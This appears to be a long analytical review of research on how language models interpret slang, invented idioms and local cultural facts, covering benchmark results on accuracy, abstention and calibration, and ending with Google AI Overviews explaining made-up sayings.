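Seeing a word in a single sentence helped a lot, but the commercial models still failed to fully define about two-thirds of the newer words. Multiple-choice scores were much higher. GPT-3.5 Turbo could define only one in 1,000 of the newer words, yet it chose the right one 63% of the time, when guessing would get 25%. The wrong options included another new word formed in the same way and a near-synonym that clashed with the sentence, so the questions weren't trivial. But a model can often pick the right word without being able to define it, so a high multiple-choice score is weak evidence that a user would get a good definition.

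A judge model marked each definition as exact, partly right or wrong, and only exact ones counted as successes. Claude Sonnet 5 failed on 58% of the newer words even when it saw them used in a sentence. That figure is not a rate of confident errors, because some of those answers were probably partly right and others may have been admissions that it didn't know. The judge agreed with a human rater on 81% of answers.

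Models can also define a word correctly but get its origin wrong. When Kim and colleagues asked commercial models to choose from six options how a word had been formed, the models were right for 53.9% of the older words, and for only 57.2% when given the definition. Denitto and Savoldi saw similar mistakes in English. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recognized "enbian" as a queer identity term but invented a Chinese origin for it. Llama 4 Scout explained "twimbo" as a blend of "twink" and "bear", although the second half comes from "bimbo". People who ask what a word means will often be told its origin too, and have no reason to trust that part less.

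The Korean test covers only words with a new form, leaving out old words with new senses, like "bear", because it is hard to date when a sense became established. Such words are a large part of slang. Wu and Sun (2025), in *How do Language Models Generate Slang*, found a fairly even mix of new coinages and reused words in an online slang dictionary. When they asked GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B to invent slang, both models strongly favoured new coinages. If models have the same bias when reading, they might overlook the slang sense of a common word, but this is speculation, because the study compared only the slang that models write.

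### Queer slang, alone and in context

Denitto and Savoldi did include reused words. They ran four models on 1,024 Urban Dictionary sentences covering 77 queer terms. For two of the models, they also checked by hand 50 definitions generated from the term alone and 50 generated with an example sentence and a prompt saying that the term was queer slang.

| Model and condition | Right | Partly right | Wrong |
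|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, term alone | 70% | 4% | 26% |
| Llama 4 Scout, term alone | 64% | 8% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, sentence and slang prompt | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Scout, sentence and slang prompt | 90% | 10% | 0% |

Each row has 50 answers, so 26% and 28% differ by one answer, and zero wrong answers is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 6%. The improvement is still far too large to be due to chance, so context looks like a promising remedy. The hand check can't show whether the sentence or the slang prompt helped more, because the second condition added both.

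The "wrong" label covers answers that would affect a user very differently. Claude defined "ace" as great success or skill and missed the sense related to asexuality, which is a reasonable answer to a question about the word alone. Llama invented a meaning for "AFAB", a well-established abbreviation of "assigned female at birth". The label also covers answers that described a term as unknown. The percentages don't separate these cases, so the rate of confident errors must be below 26% for Claude and 28% for Llama, but we can't tell how far below.

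Llama also often began by saying that it couldn't identify a term, then worked out a correct or partly correct meaning. Both models failed to define "lesbotorium" on its own but inferred its meaning when it appeared in a sentence. A disclaimer is appropriate when a model is working out a word it has never seen, but disclaimers are less useful as a warning of wrong answers if they also accompany many right ones.

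Anyone relying on the automatic scores alone would have missed most of this. The researchers used BERTScore, which compares the meaning of a generated definition with that of a reference definition. Claude scored 0.85 with the term alone and 0.86 with the sentence and slang prompt, but its share of right answers in the hand check rose from 70% to 100%. Similar BERTScores across conditions therefore aren't good evidence that a model performs equally well in all of them.

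### Producing Australian and Indian slang

*Far Out* (Dilsiz, Srirag and Joshi, 2026) required models to supply the slang themselves. The researchers collected 313 Australian and 64 Indian English expressions, removed them from example sentences, and asked models to fill the gaps. Some sentences came from Urban Dictionary, and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the others. The seven models were all small, with at most 7 billion parameters, and ran on a laptop.

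The models produced the exact expression about 3% of the time. When four of them chose from four options, they were right 49% of the time on average, compared with 25% for guessing. They did better on Indian slang (54%) than on Australian slang (44%). Qwen3 4B had the best result, choosing correctly in 80% of the Indian sentences written by Gemini.

The 3% figure is weak evidence about whether the models understood slang. In "we'll knock off at 11 for smoko", a model that filled the gap with "lunch" or "a break" instead of "smoko" would have written a sensible sentence but scored zero. The task also hid the slang expression, so the model had no chance to interpret it. Three of the models date from 2018 and 2019 and probably could not produce a phrase of several words, since the researchers took only their top prediction for the gap.

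The multiple-choice task has the opposite problem, because some questions are too easy. One asks the model to complete "I just got bitten by a ____" with "mossie", "gonski", "ripping" or "munted". "Ripping" and "munted" don't fit the grammar, so a model that knows none of the words could still narrow the choice to two. The wrong options were random slang from the same country, so there were probably many questions like this.

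Native speakers sorted into five types 120 of the OLMo 2 7B answers that were least similar in meaning to the missing expression.

| Type of error | Answers | Missing expression | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal word for the same thing | 13 | maggot bag (a meat pie) | pie |
| Similar meaning, but not regional | 22 | absolute unit (a very large person) | behemoth |
| Related topic, different meaning | 20 | bogan (an unsophisticated working-class person) | heavy metal band |
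| Misread situation | 27 | a kangaroo loose in the top paddock (not very bright) | more to this picture |
| Incoherent or unrelated | 38 | amber fluid (beer) | 34 |

Incoherent or unrelated answers were the largest group, although the paper's text lists three other types as the most frequent. Half of the incoherent or unrelated answers came from the Australian sentences on Urban Dictionary, which even people may find confusing when the word is missing.

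Dilsiz and colleagues argue that answers such as "pie" and "behemoth" show that models understand the content but can't produce the regional expression. A simpler explanation is that the rest of the sentence made it clear that someone was eating a pie, so the model could have written "pie" without knowing what "maggot bag" means. To find out whether a model knows an expression, the researchers would have to show it the expression and ask what it means, as Denitto and Savoldi did.

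These tests don't measure confidence. The models couldn't hedge because the researchers instructed them to return only the answer, and the researchers did not report the probabilities of the answers.

### Children's slang and content moderation

Misreading slang has more serious consequences when a model is checking children's messages for bullying. *Understanding Gen Alpha's Digital Language* (Mehta and Giunchiglia, 2025) tested how well four models, 24 children aged 11–14, 18 parents and 12 professional moderators understood 100 expressions used by children born since 2010. Mehta was in middle school herself. The figures are percentages of correct answers, rounded to whole numbers.

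| Group or model | Basic meaning | How context changes it | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 98 | 96 | 92 |
| Moderators | 72 | 45 | 38 |
| Parents | 68 | 42 | 35 |
| Claude | 68 | 56 | 42 |
| GPT-4 | 64 | 52 | 38 |
| Gemini | 62 | 49 | 36 |
| Llama 3 | 58 | 42 | 33 |

The meaning of "let him cook" depends on context. Players in one gaming chat said it in admiration of someone who was about to win a tournament. In another chat, it was a sarcastic reply about a player who thought he could win a fight, and laughter and skull emojis followed. The words are all familiar, so a model that knows only the admiring sense would have no obvious reason to doubt that reading.

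The models did about as well as the adults, and some were better at context. But adults would be the ones checking a model's decisions, and a moderator who misses most of the harmful uses is unlikely to notice when a model misses them too.

Some of the children's advantage comes from the study's design. The researchers scored answers against interpretations that children of the same generation had validated. That is a sensible way to define what slang means, but it makes the children's 98% score less surprising.

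The models also had a harder task than the examples suggest, because the prompts printed in the paper give only the expression, without context, and ask how its meaning might vary between platforms or what harm it might do. A model asked about "let him cook" has to think of the sarcastic use without any cues. The scores therefore don't show how often a model would misread a real conversation, where laughter and skull emojis might signal the sarcasm. The study also collected no confidence scores, and its models are now well out of date.

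### Fake Persian idioms

The tests so far used real slang. Hosseini, Yousefzadeh and Yaghoobzadeh (2026), in *FFE-HALLU*, instead tested whether models notice that an expression is fake. They assembled 200 invented Persian idioms and proverbs of four kinds:

- **A changed word.** The real proverb "The moon won't stay behind the clouds" became "The sun won't stay behind the clouds".
- **A reversed meaning.** "A wise enemy is better than a foolish friend" became "A foolish friend is better than a wise enemy".
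- **An imitated structure.** GPT-4o wrote new sayings with the rhythm and sentence patterns of Persian proverbs.
- **Invented cultural background.** GPT-4o wrote sayings that mention familiar figures, customs or stories from Persian culture but refer to events that never happened.

People made the first two kinds and reviewed the ones GPT-4o wrote. Two native speakers confirmed that none of the 200 appears in dictionaries or natural use. Models generally did better on the changed words and invented cultural background than on the reversed meanings and imitated structures.

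The researchers asked about every fake in two ways, once whether it was real and once whether it was fake. The wording made a big difference. The last column below is not in the paper but follows from its figures. If a model accepts x% of the fakes under one wording and y% under the other, and its two judgements agree for g% of them, then the share it accepts under both is

both = (x + y − (100 − g)) / 2

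For GPT-4.1, whose judgements agreed for 86% of the fakes, this gives (21.5 + 7.5 − 14) / 2 = 7.5%.

| Model | Worse wording | Better wording | Average | Accepted under both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 21.5% | 7.5% | 14.5% | 7.5% |
| Qwen3 235B | 37.0% | 4.5% | 20.75% | 3.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 39.5% | 2.5% | 21.0% | 1.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 63.0% | 3.5% | 33.25% | 2.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 78.5% | 45.0% | 61.75% | 43.5% |
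| Gemma 3 27B | 94.5% | 72.0% | 83.25% | 71.0% |

The paper is inconsistent about which wording led to more errors. According to the main text, models did worse when asked "Is this fake?", which would mean they leaned towards answering "no" to both questions. But the appendix prints the two prompts under the opposite labels. If those labels are right, models did worse on "Is this real?" and leaned towards "yes". Either way, DeepSeek-V3 contradicted itself on 61.5% of the fakes by giving the same answer to both questions.

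The researchers didn't measure confidence, but these results are relevant to it because one rough way to check a model's confidence is to ask again in different words. This would have exposed nearly all of DeepSeek-V3's false acceptances, since it accepted only 2.5% of the fakes under both wordings. It would have helped little with Gemma, which accepted 71% under both. The average false acceptance rates don't show this difference. GPT-4.1 had the lowest average, yet it accepted slightly more fakes under both wordings than the two DeepSeek models and Qwen3 did.

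The main weakness of the test is that every expression in it is fake. A model that rejected everything would get a perfect score, even if it rejected the best-known proverbs in Persian. Qwen3 might be a bit like this, because it rejected most of the fakes but knew few real idioms in the other tasks. A better test would mix real and fake idioms, ask the model how likely each one is to be real, and use the answers to calculate an AUROC.

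Some of the fake expressions are also debatable. Someone could easily say that the sun won't stay behind the clouds, by mistake or for effect, and be understood. A model that accepts this as a variant makes a smaller error than one that confirms an event that never happened.

### Inventing idioms instead of recalling them

Hosseini and colleagues also had the models supply Persian idioms, which tests knowledge more directly. In one task, the models had to name an idiom or proverb that expresses a given meaning. In another, they had to give a Persian equivalent for an English idiom. Each task had 200 items. "Invented" in the table includes literal phrases and word-for-word translations, and the remaining answers were real idioms with the wrong meaning.

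| Model | From a meaning: right | From a meaning: invented | Translation: right | Translation: invented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 60.5% | 20.5% | 65.0% | 25.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 50.0% | 15.0% | 60.0% | 31.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 48.5% | 27.0% | 32.0% | 56.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17.5% | 42.0% | 30.5% | 62.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 22.5% | 39.5% | 15.0% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3 235B | 7.0% | 69.5% | 4.5% | 94.0% |

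A Persian idiom likens people who think themselves superior to a special thread spun separately. One model offered "a mouse in a haystack" instead, which is not a Persian idiom. Another changed the classical line that a teacher's strictness is better than a father's love, so that it praised beatings by the teacher. A learner of Persian could easily repeat either mistake.

A model's ability to recall real idioms doesn't predict whether it can spot a fake. Claude invented the fewest idioms when asked to name one, but accepted 61.75% of the fake idioms it was given. Qwen3 accepted only 20.75% of the fakes but invented an idiom in most of its own answers.

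The prompt for the first task told the models to output only the expression, which left them little room to say they didn't know one. The 69.5% therefore measures how often Qwen3 invents an idiom when it has to answer. In an ordinary chat it might abstain more often, or add that it wasn't sure.

The same study gives a reason to be careful with tests that use a model as the judge. Hosseini and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro grade these answers with access to web search, and compared their grades with those of native speakers. When the task was to name an idiom from its meaning, GPT-4.1's grades matched the human ones for 62–72% of the answers, depending on which model had written them, and Gemini's matched for 65–76%. Even with this access, GPT-4.1 often mistook invented idioms for real ones that had a different meaning.

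All six models that answered these questions were available by spring 2025. The results show that false acceptance can be very common, but they don't reliably indicate how common it is in today's best models.

### Invented expressions with a definition

A model can do much better with an invented expression if someone explains it first. Bonial, Bonn and Tayyar Madabushi (2025), in *Dancing with Deer*, made up ten English expressions, including "to wink at Pringles", meaning to take a brief break for something fun or frivolous. They gave GPT-4o each definition with an example, then asked it to interpret the expression in a new sentence, such as "I'm so stressed, I need to wink at a lot more than Pringles." GPT-4o interpreted all ten correctly.

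This doesn't conflict with the Persian results, because the prompt gave the expressions' meanings and GPT-4o didn't have to decide whether they existed. But its skill suggests why false acceptance is easy. A model that can make sense of winking at Pringles can probably find a plausible meaning for almost any phrase, including one a user just made up, as Google's search summaries did with invented idioms in 2025.

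GPT-4o did less well when a question combined two of the invented expressions. One question used "dance with the deer", meaning to have a deep conversation, and "drown the cables", meaning to overwhelm communication. The premise was that clear instructions were all anyone needed to dance with the deer, and the model had to decide whether people were likely to be "dancing with different species of deer" if the cables were dry. GPT-4o answered seven of ten such questions acceptably, and OpenAI's reasoning model o1 answered six.

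The grading of these questions was rather subjective. On the question about the deer, GPT-4o chose "not enough information", and so did two of the three people who took the test. The researchers marked GPT-4o wrong and the people right, because only the people's explanations showed they had understood the metaphors. Two of the three test-takers had also co-written the study. Bonial and colleagues describe the experiments as exploratory, and ten questions are too few to rank the models.

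They added two questions on real new slang, again with definitions, and GPT-4o disagreed with most of the people on both. One was about an album by the singer Charli XCX and the phrase "brat summer". In the other, someone shouts "Bro got that skibidi rizz!" about a teacher, and the task was to decide whether the teacher should feel complimented or insulted. "Rizz" means charisma, while "skibidi" has no fixed meaning but often a negative one. Most of the people, who were familiar with the slang, said that there wasn't enough information to tell. This is only one question, but GPT-4o committed itself to an answer even though the prompt explicitly offered the option of saying there wasn't enough information.

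## Tests on local cultural knowledge

A model can write fluent Korean without knowing whose portrait is on the 50,000 won note. Most multilingual tests would miss this gap because researchers usually build them by translating English questions. Local people wrote the questions for most of the tests below. Several of these tests also count how often a model declines to answer or record its stated confidence, so they come closer than the slang tests to measuring how often models are confidently wrong.

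### Translated and locally written questions

A translated exam tests whether a model can use what it knows in another language, but not whether it knows much about the places where people speak that language. Some researchers try to fix this by replacing the country named in a question with another. Branco, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés*, point out that this method once produced a question in Chinese about the main dish at Thanksgiving, which people in China don't celebrate.

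Model rankings can change substantially when local people write the questions. For *KoSimpleQA*, Ko, Chae and colleagues (2025) had annotators write 938 short factual questions about Korea, on subjects from ancient history to television variety shows. Llama 3.1 70B was the best of the open-weight models they tested on SimpleQA, a similar test in English. On the Korean questions it got 15.6% right, half the score of HCX SEED 14B, a Korean model a fifth of its size that had done much worse on SimpleQA.

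Questions about local culture have no exact counterparts elsewhere, so scores are hard to compare across cultures. If a model does worse on questions about Korean television than on those about American television, the Korean questions may be more obscure.

### How native speakers wrote MSQA

*MSQA* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, July 2026) is the most detailed test of this kind. It contains 1,064 questions in 11 language groups, including English, Chinese, Thai and Malay. One Malay question asks how many times the Murut Kolor people strike a gong called the *taliwi* at the end of a man's burial, and how many times for a woman.

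Native speakers took facts from sources in their own language, including encyclopedias, laws, dictionaries and online forums. They turned each fact into a question with one short answer that wouldn't change over time. Software then checked whether the answer was correct and unambiguous. GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and Doubao, a Chinese model, tried each question in five runs. People reviewed any question that the models answered correctly in more than three runs, and could revise it, replace it or lower its difficulty rating. Finally, reviewers fluent in the language compared the answer with further sources.

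Chen and colleagues asked 21 models each question five times, in the original language. Gemini 3.1 Pro graded each reply as right, wrong or an abstention.

### Guessing and abstaining

| Model | Right | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.9% | 2.6% | 29.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 55.1% | 1.7% | 43.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 50.4% | 1.6% | 48.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48.1% | 17.8% | 34.1% |
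| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.5% | 38.8% | 21.7% |
| Qwen3-Next | 24.9% | 10.1% | 64.9% |

GPT-5.5 got more questions right than Claude Opus 4.7 but gave twice as many wrong answers. Its hallucination rate works out to 96%, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 4.7.

Which model is more useful depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If a right answer earns one point and an abstention earns nothing, Claude Opus 4.7 scores higher than GPT-5.5 when a wrong answer loses more than about 0.73 points. GPT-5.5 might therefore be the better choice for settling a casual argument, where a mistake does little harm, but not for planning a funeral in another country.

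Chen and colleagues rank the models by a score called F, which rewards right answers and penalizes both errors and abstentions. If c is the share of right answers and a is the share of abstentions, their definition simplifies to

F = 2c / (2 − a)

On a scale of 0 to 100, Claude Opus 4.7 scored over 60 in French, Indonesian, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish, but 11.3 in Chinese, 16.9 in Thai and 30.8 in Russian. Chen and colleagues take the Chinese and Thai scores as a sign of uneven cultural coverage. However, the model's totals show that much of the drop came from questions it declined to answer.

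When a model never abstains, F equals its accuracy. If Claude Opus 4.7 had answered every question in Chinese, Thai and Russian, its scores would mean about 276 wrong answers per run, but it gave only about 231 per run across all 11 languages. The published totals imply that it abstained on at least 60% of the questions in those three languages.

This doesn't necessarily mean it recognized what it didn't know. The earlier Claude Opus 4.6 scored 43.9, 51.0 and 59.0 in the same three languages, so the newer model may have declined many questions it could have answered. MSQA also counts incomplete replies as abstentions, so a technical fault may have caused some of them.

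### Stated confidence

In a separate calibration test, Chen and colleagues asked models to rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100 and instructed them not to overstate their knowledge. For most models, only 20–50% of the answers given with a confidence above 90 were correct.

Suppose a travel company publishes a model's answers about local customs only when the stated confidence is above 90. Of every 100 answers it publishes, between 50 and 80 would be wrong.

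Chen and colleagues report ECE on a scale of 0 to 100, so a value of 34.1 is the same as 0.341 on the usual scale. The values they give include:

| Model | ECE (0–100) |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 34.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 39.1 |
| Doubao-2.0-lite | 56.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 58.9 |
| Qwen3-Next | 68.2 |

GPT-5.2's calibration, which they call reasonable, is reasonable only compared with the other models'. Its confidence and accuracy typically differ by 34 points, which is too much for its stated confidence to be much use as a probability.

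Gemini's expected calibration error (ECE) is too high to fit its accuracy in the main test. A model that is right 67.9% of the time can be overconfident by at most 32.1 points on average, because confidence can't exceed 100%. Unless Gemini was also badly underconfident on many answers, it must have got fewer questions right in the calibration test. Similarly, DeepSeek-V3.2 got 39.0% right in the main test but 18.5% in a later test of web search. The follow-up tests may have used harder questions, so their results may not apply to MSQA as a whole.

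### Repeated answers, web search and types of error

Chen and colleagues also had models answer each question up to 32 times. They counted how often at least one answer was right (best-of-N) and how often every answer was right (worst-of-N). The gap between the two was wide, which they interpret as a sign of unstable knowledge.

Some of that gap is simple arithmetic. If a model has a probability p of answering a question correctly each time, independently, then

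best-of-N = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ and worst-of-N = pᴺ

If each of 32 answers independently has a 0.1 chance of being correct, the best-of-N score (at least one correct) is 97% and the worst-of-N score (all correct) is practically zero. The same gap would appear with questions about chemistry. A user also can't achieve the best-of-N score, because picking the right answer out of 32 requires already knowing it.

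Unstable answers could still be a useful warning. If a model names a different festival each time, a user who asks twice will notice. Similarly, rewording the question exposed many false acceptances of invented Persian idioms. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether disagreement between answers predicts errors.

Web search raised the scores of GPT-5.2 and Doubao-2.0-lite by only 4–5 points and did not improve DeepSeek-V3.2's score. In another comparison, the score was 21.1 without search, 25.9 with search, and 25.5 when the questions were translated into English without search. An audit found direct evidence in English for only 43 of the 913 non-English questions, so a search engine that favours English pages would miss most of the answers. These results come from one search system and a few models.

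Of the wrong answers the researchers classified, 47% confused one custom, belief or symbol with another. Models often got the general topic right but gave something better known internationally in place of the local answer. Another 21% mixed up historical events or dates, and 19% involved the wrong local term or idiom. Chen and colleagues give an invented example of the first kind of error, in which a shopping assistant recommends a Japanese condolence envelope tied with a knot meant for occasions that people expect to recur, and most customers from abroad wouldn't spot the mistake.

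### The same Korean facts in two languages

Ko and colleagues also measured confidence. They translated their Korean questions into English, which shows the effect of changing the language while the facts stay the same. They calculated expected calibration error (ECE) only for questions that a model attempted.

| Model and language | Right | Abstained | Wrong | ECE (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
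| HCX SEED 14B, Korean | 31.6% | 6.1% | 62.3% | 61.5 |
| HCX SEED 14B, English | 8.5% | 44.9% | 46.7% | 65.7 |
| Kanana 1.5 8B, Korean | 27.7% | 1.2% | 71.0% | 64.1 |
| Kanana 1.5 8B, English | 10.6% | 3.3% | 86.1% | 61.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, Korean | 15.6% | 0.2% | 84.1% | 71.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, English | 27.2% | 40.5% | 32.4% | 29.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B, Korean | 28.3% | 0.0% | 71.7% | 70.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B, English | 27.6% | 0.1% | 72.3% | 62.3 |

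On the Korean versions, HCX SEED and Kanana, which Korean companies developed, had a lower ECE than Llama because they got more answers right. This doesn't show that local models are better at recognizing what they don't know, since the two Korean models seem to have been slightly more confident than Llama. If a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence is roughly its accuracy on attempted questions plus its ECE, which comes to about 95% for HCX SEED, 92% for Kanana and 87% for Llama.

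Local training data probably improves accuracy. In a small test on MSQA's 84 French questions, a French-oriented model with 1.7 billion parameters got 11 right, and a general multilingual model of the same size got 3. Neither this test nor the Korean one shows that local data makes a model more cautious.

Gemma's average confidence in Korean works out at about 98%, but about 72% of its answers were wrong. For the average to be that high, more than four-fifths of the answers must have had confidence above 90%, so a rule of trusting only those answers would filter out very little.

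When asked in Korean, Llama almost never abstained and was wrong 84% of the time. When asked about the same facts in English, it abstained on 40.5% of the questions, and its ECE fell by more than half. The obscurity of the facts therefore can't fully explain its overconfidence in Korean. Perhaps its developers trained it to say "I don't know" mainly in English. HCX SEED also abstained far more in English, but Gemma hardly abstained in either language, so the difference doesn't hold for every model.

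Reasoning before answering can make a model much less likely to abstain. With reasoning switched on, HCX SEED's abstentions on the English versions fell from 44.9% to 0.6%. Its right answers rose from 8.5% to 15.3%, but its wrong answers rose from 46.7% to 84.1%.

Ko and colleagues also graded strictly, counting a reply as wrong if the model said it didn't know because no clear records existed, when they did. A looser rule would give somewhat higher abstention rates. The models they tested are small or old by the standards of late 2026.

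### Is the problem culture or difficulty?

Selecting hard questions can make a well-calibrated model look overconfident. Suppose a model answers each of 1,000 questions with 80% confidence and gets 800 right, so it is perfectly calibrated. The researchers then discard 700 of the questions it got right because they are too easy. The model got 100 of the remaining 300 right, so its accuracy on them is 33% while its confidence is still 80%.

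Both tests involved some selection of this kind. GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and Doubao helped screen MSQA's questions, and later versions of all three were among the models tested. Ko and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of four leading models had failed it. The effect is strongest for the models that did the screening, but extends to any model that can answer roughly the same questions. The selection might also have helped Gemini and Claude in the MSQA ranking, since neither took part in the screening.

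Gemini 3.1 Pro's role as judge seems to be a smaller problem. People checked 600 of its verdicts and agreed with 98% of them, and the rate was also 98% for verdicts on its own answers. They checked whether a reply contained the reference answer, but not whether the reference answer was correct. The paper gives 1916 as the reference answer to a question about when Brazil became a united kingdom with Portugal. The correct year is 1815, so unless 1916 is a misprint in the paper, the judge would have marked correct replies as wrong.

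The hard-easy effect shows that overconfidence on hard questions isn't specific to culture. On SimpleQA, whose questions are obscure but not chosen to test local culture, Chhikara found an expected calibration error (ECE) for GPT-4o equivalent to 45 on MSQA's scale, which is within the range Chen and colleagues report.

To settle this, we would need to compare calibration across languages at equal accuracy, but Chen and colleagues don't report calibration separately for each language or difficulty level. They do show that accuracy falls on harder questions, with eight models averaging 54.7 on the easy and medium questions and 38.9 on the hard ones.

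Kale (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, came closer to separating the two. He tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on English trivia, the same trivia translated into Marathi (an Indian language), and 201 questions that native speakers wrote from Marathi news reports. The models stated their confidence after answering. The table converts his ECE values to the 0–100 scale.

| Questions | GPT-5.4, ECE | GPT-5.4, AUROC | Claude, ECE | Claude, AUROC |
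|---|---|---|---|---|
| English trivia | 19.4 | 0.61 | 7.7 | 0.70 |
| Same trivia in Marathi | 18.9 | not given | 12.2 | not given |
| Local Marathi questions | 28.7 | 0.58 | 25.5 | 0.62 |
| English mathematics | 31.5 | 0.75 | 10.8 | 0.79 |
| English logic puzzles | 28.6 | 0.69 | 47.2 | 0.70 |

Translation changed expected calibration error (ECE) little for GPT-5.4 and modestly for Claude, while the local questions raised it for both. The gap was wider when the models stated their confidence before answering. ECE on the local questions was then 42.1 for GPT-5.4 and 37.8 for Claude.

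Kale warns that the local questions differ from the trivia questions in more ways than being local. He doesn't report how many local questions the models got right, so those questions may just have been harder. Some may also be impossible to answer reliably, such as one that asks which city the politician Bachchu Kadu was visiting in 2023, when he presumably visited several.

The results on English logic puzzles also count against a purely cultural explanation. GPT-5.4 had about the same ECE on the puzzles as on the local questions, and Claude's was much higher on the puzzles. This comparison is rough too, because a limit on reply length may have cut off some long solutions. The AUROC results suggest more of a difference, since confidence separated right answers from wrong ones less well on the local questions than on the puzzles. But GPT-5.4 did almost as badly on English trivia, so the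 local results may reflect a weakness in judging factual recall that also affects English trivia.

### African and Arab countries, and newer models

Afolabi and colleagues tested models newer than any in MSQA. GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 each got 28% right when asked in English for official statistics about Nigeria, and Grok 4.6 got 29%. On the same questions about the United Kingdom and the United States, they got 66–79% right.

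The researchers also asked the Nigerian questions in Nigerian languages but requested answers in English, to check whether the models knew the facts but couldn't express them in those languages. Average accuracy changed by less than 2 points in every language. Models did no better on old facts than on new ones, answering only 9.2% of the questions about the 2006 census correctly. Afolabi and colleagues suspect the figures are hard to learn because they sit in tables inside PDF reports, while training text is mostly prose.

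Language may matter more for everyday culture. *Afri-MCQA* (2026) contains about 7,500 questions and answers by native speakers of 15 African languages. Open-weight models did poorly on it, and their accuracy was close to zero on open-ended questions asked in an African language about images. Afolabi and colleagues say its main conclusion is that understanding the language is the bigger obstacle. Both findings could be right, because a model that never learned a statistic can't recall it in any language.

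Branco and colleagues' review describes a test covering 22 Arab countries, on which the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 2024, scored well over 60%. None of these results includes calibration. *Calibrated to Whom?* (2026) reports that the decision model Jev was less confident in Arabic than in English. But the questions were about values, such as what matters in an ideal job, so there were no correct answers to compare Jev's confidence with.

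### When the question doesn't name a country

People rarely mention their country when they ask about the drinking age or the emergency number. A model then has to respond with a clarifying question, answers for several countries, or an answer for one assumed country. An answer that is correct for the assumed country can be wrong for the user without sounding uncertain.

Saha, Pandey and Choudhury (2025), in *Meta-Cultural Competence*, tested whether a model becomes less sure when the country is missing. They took 125 questions about China, India, Iran, Kenya and the United States from a dataset called GeoMLAMA. Removing the country names left 25 questions, such as "Which side do people usually keep when driving?" They then measured how widely Llama 3.1 8B spread its probability over the answer options, using entropy (H), and calculated

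Δ = H(no country named) − H(country named)

A model that understands that customs vary should be less sure when it doesn't know the country, so Δ should be positive.

| Country named | Average Δ | Questions with positive Δ | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | −0.02 | 40% | 44% |
| India | −0.05 | 48% | 44% |
| Iran | −0.29 | 24% | 44% |
| Kenya | −0.11 | 40% | 48% |
| United States | 0.09 | 48% | 36% |

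For every country, Δ was positive for fewer than half of the questions, so the model was usually at least as sure when it couldn't know which answer applied. Only Iran's average Δ is clearly different from zero, given how much the 25 questions varied. A negative Δ isn't always a fault, because a model that knows little about Iran should become less sure when a question names it. Saha and colleagues present the experiment as an illustration, and it covers one small model.

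*Location Not Found* (Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues, 2026) was a larger test of which country models assume when a question doesn't name one. It put 44 such questions to 32 models in 12 languages. In the 11 languages other than English, 50% of the replies gave the American answer. That answer would fit 26% of the time by coincidence, for instance because the legal drinking age is 21 in both Indonesia and the United States.

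The American answer completely replaced the local one in only 6.5% of replies, and these are the clearest confident errors. In another 17.5%, the model gave a correct local answer but added the American one unnecessarily. In 8.7%, several options were valid and the model chose the one that matched the American answer. Models trained further as assistants favoured American answers more than their base versions did. Within a language, models also favoured large countries, so a Spanish speaker in Honduras was less likely to get a suitable answer than one in Mexico.

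Such errors can occur because a question doesn't name the country it is about. Branco and colleagues wrote 327 questions in European Portuguese that don't mention Portugal, such as what year the republican revolution took place. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 35.8% correctly. With an added instruction to assume the context of Portuguese culture, it answered 77.7% correctly, so it already had the information to answer many of the questions it had missed.

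Branco and colleagues looked for questions that chatbots get wrong and that have a different answer in other Portuguese-speaking countries. This makes the gap larger than it would be in ordinary use. Brazil also has about 20 times as many people as Portugal, so assuming a Brazilian user is a sensible guess, but the problem is that the chatbots give Brazil's date without mentioning Brazil.

Advice on behaviour shows the same pattern. In *The Culture Within* (2026), models' written responses matched documented norms better for English-speaking countries than for others, by 22–26 points when the models had no context. Naming the country cut the gap to 6–7 points. People outside the English-speaking world therefore have to supply more context than others do. Hints about where they live may not be enough, because models can work out a user's background and still not apply it, according to *LLMs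 Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (2026).

In *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (2025), GPT-4o left 64% of questions about cities unanswered when it had no context, while Llama and Gemma models almost always answered. GPT-4o left only 4% of questions from a cultural knowledge benchmark unanswered.

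## Products in use and the people who rely on them

In laboratory tests, a model usually has to answer in a set format. A product can also search the web, attach links or show no answer, and the user decides whether to believe what it shows. The evidence on products is patchier than the laboratory evidence and almost never includes confidence scores, but two experiments show how people respond to confident wording and to AI explanations of slang.

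### Google's explanations of invented sayings

In April 2025, people noticed that searching Google for a made-up phrase followed by the word "meaning" often produced an explanation. The explanations came from AI Overviews, the summaries that a language model writes at the top of Google's search results. According to one overview, "You can't lick a badger twice" meant that you can't trick someone a second time. Engadget's *You can trick Google's AI Overviews into explaining made-up idioms* describes other examples, including an explanation of "You can't golf without a fish" as a riddle about needing the right equipment, in which a golf ball might count as a fish because of its shape.

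Links made some answers look well supported. When the programmer Simon Willison tried "A swan won't prevent a hurricane", Google's AI Overview called it a saying, explained what the swan and the hurricane symbolized, and linked to two articles about "black swan" events, a term for rare and unexpected shocks. In a test of "milk the thunder" in Straight Arrow News' *Users catch Google AI Overviews inventing fake facts*, the overview cited an article that explains "steal someone's thunder" and "crying over spilt milk" but doesn't mention milking thunder.

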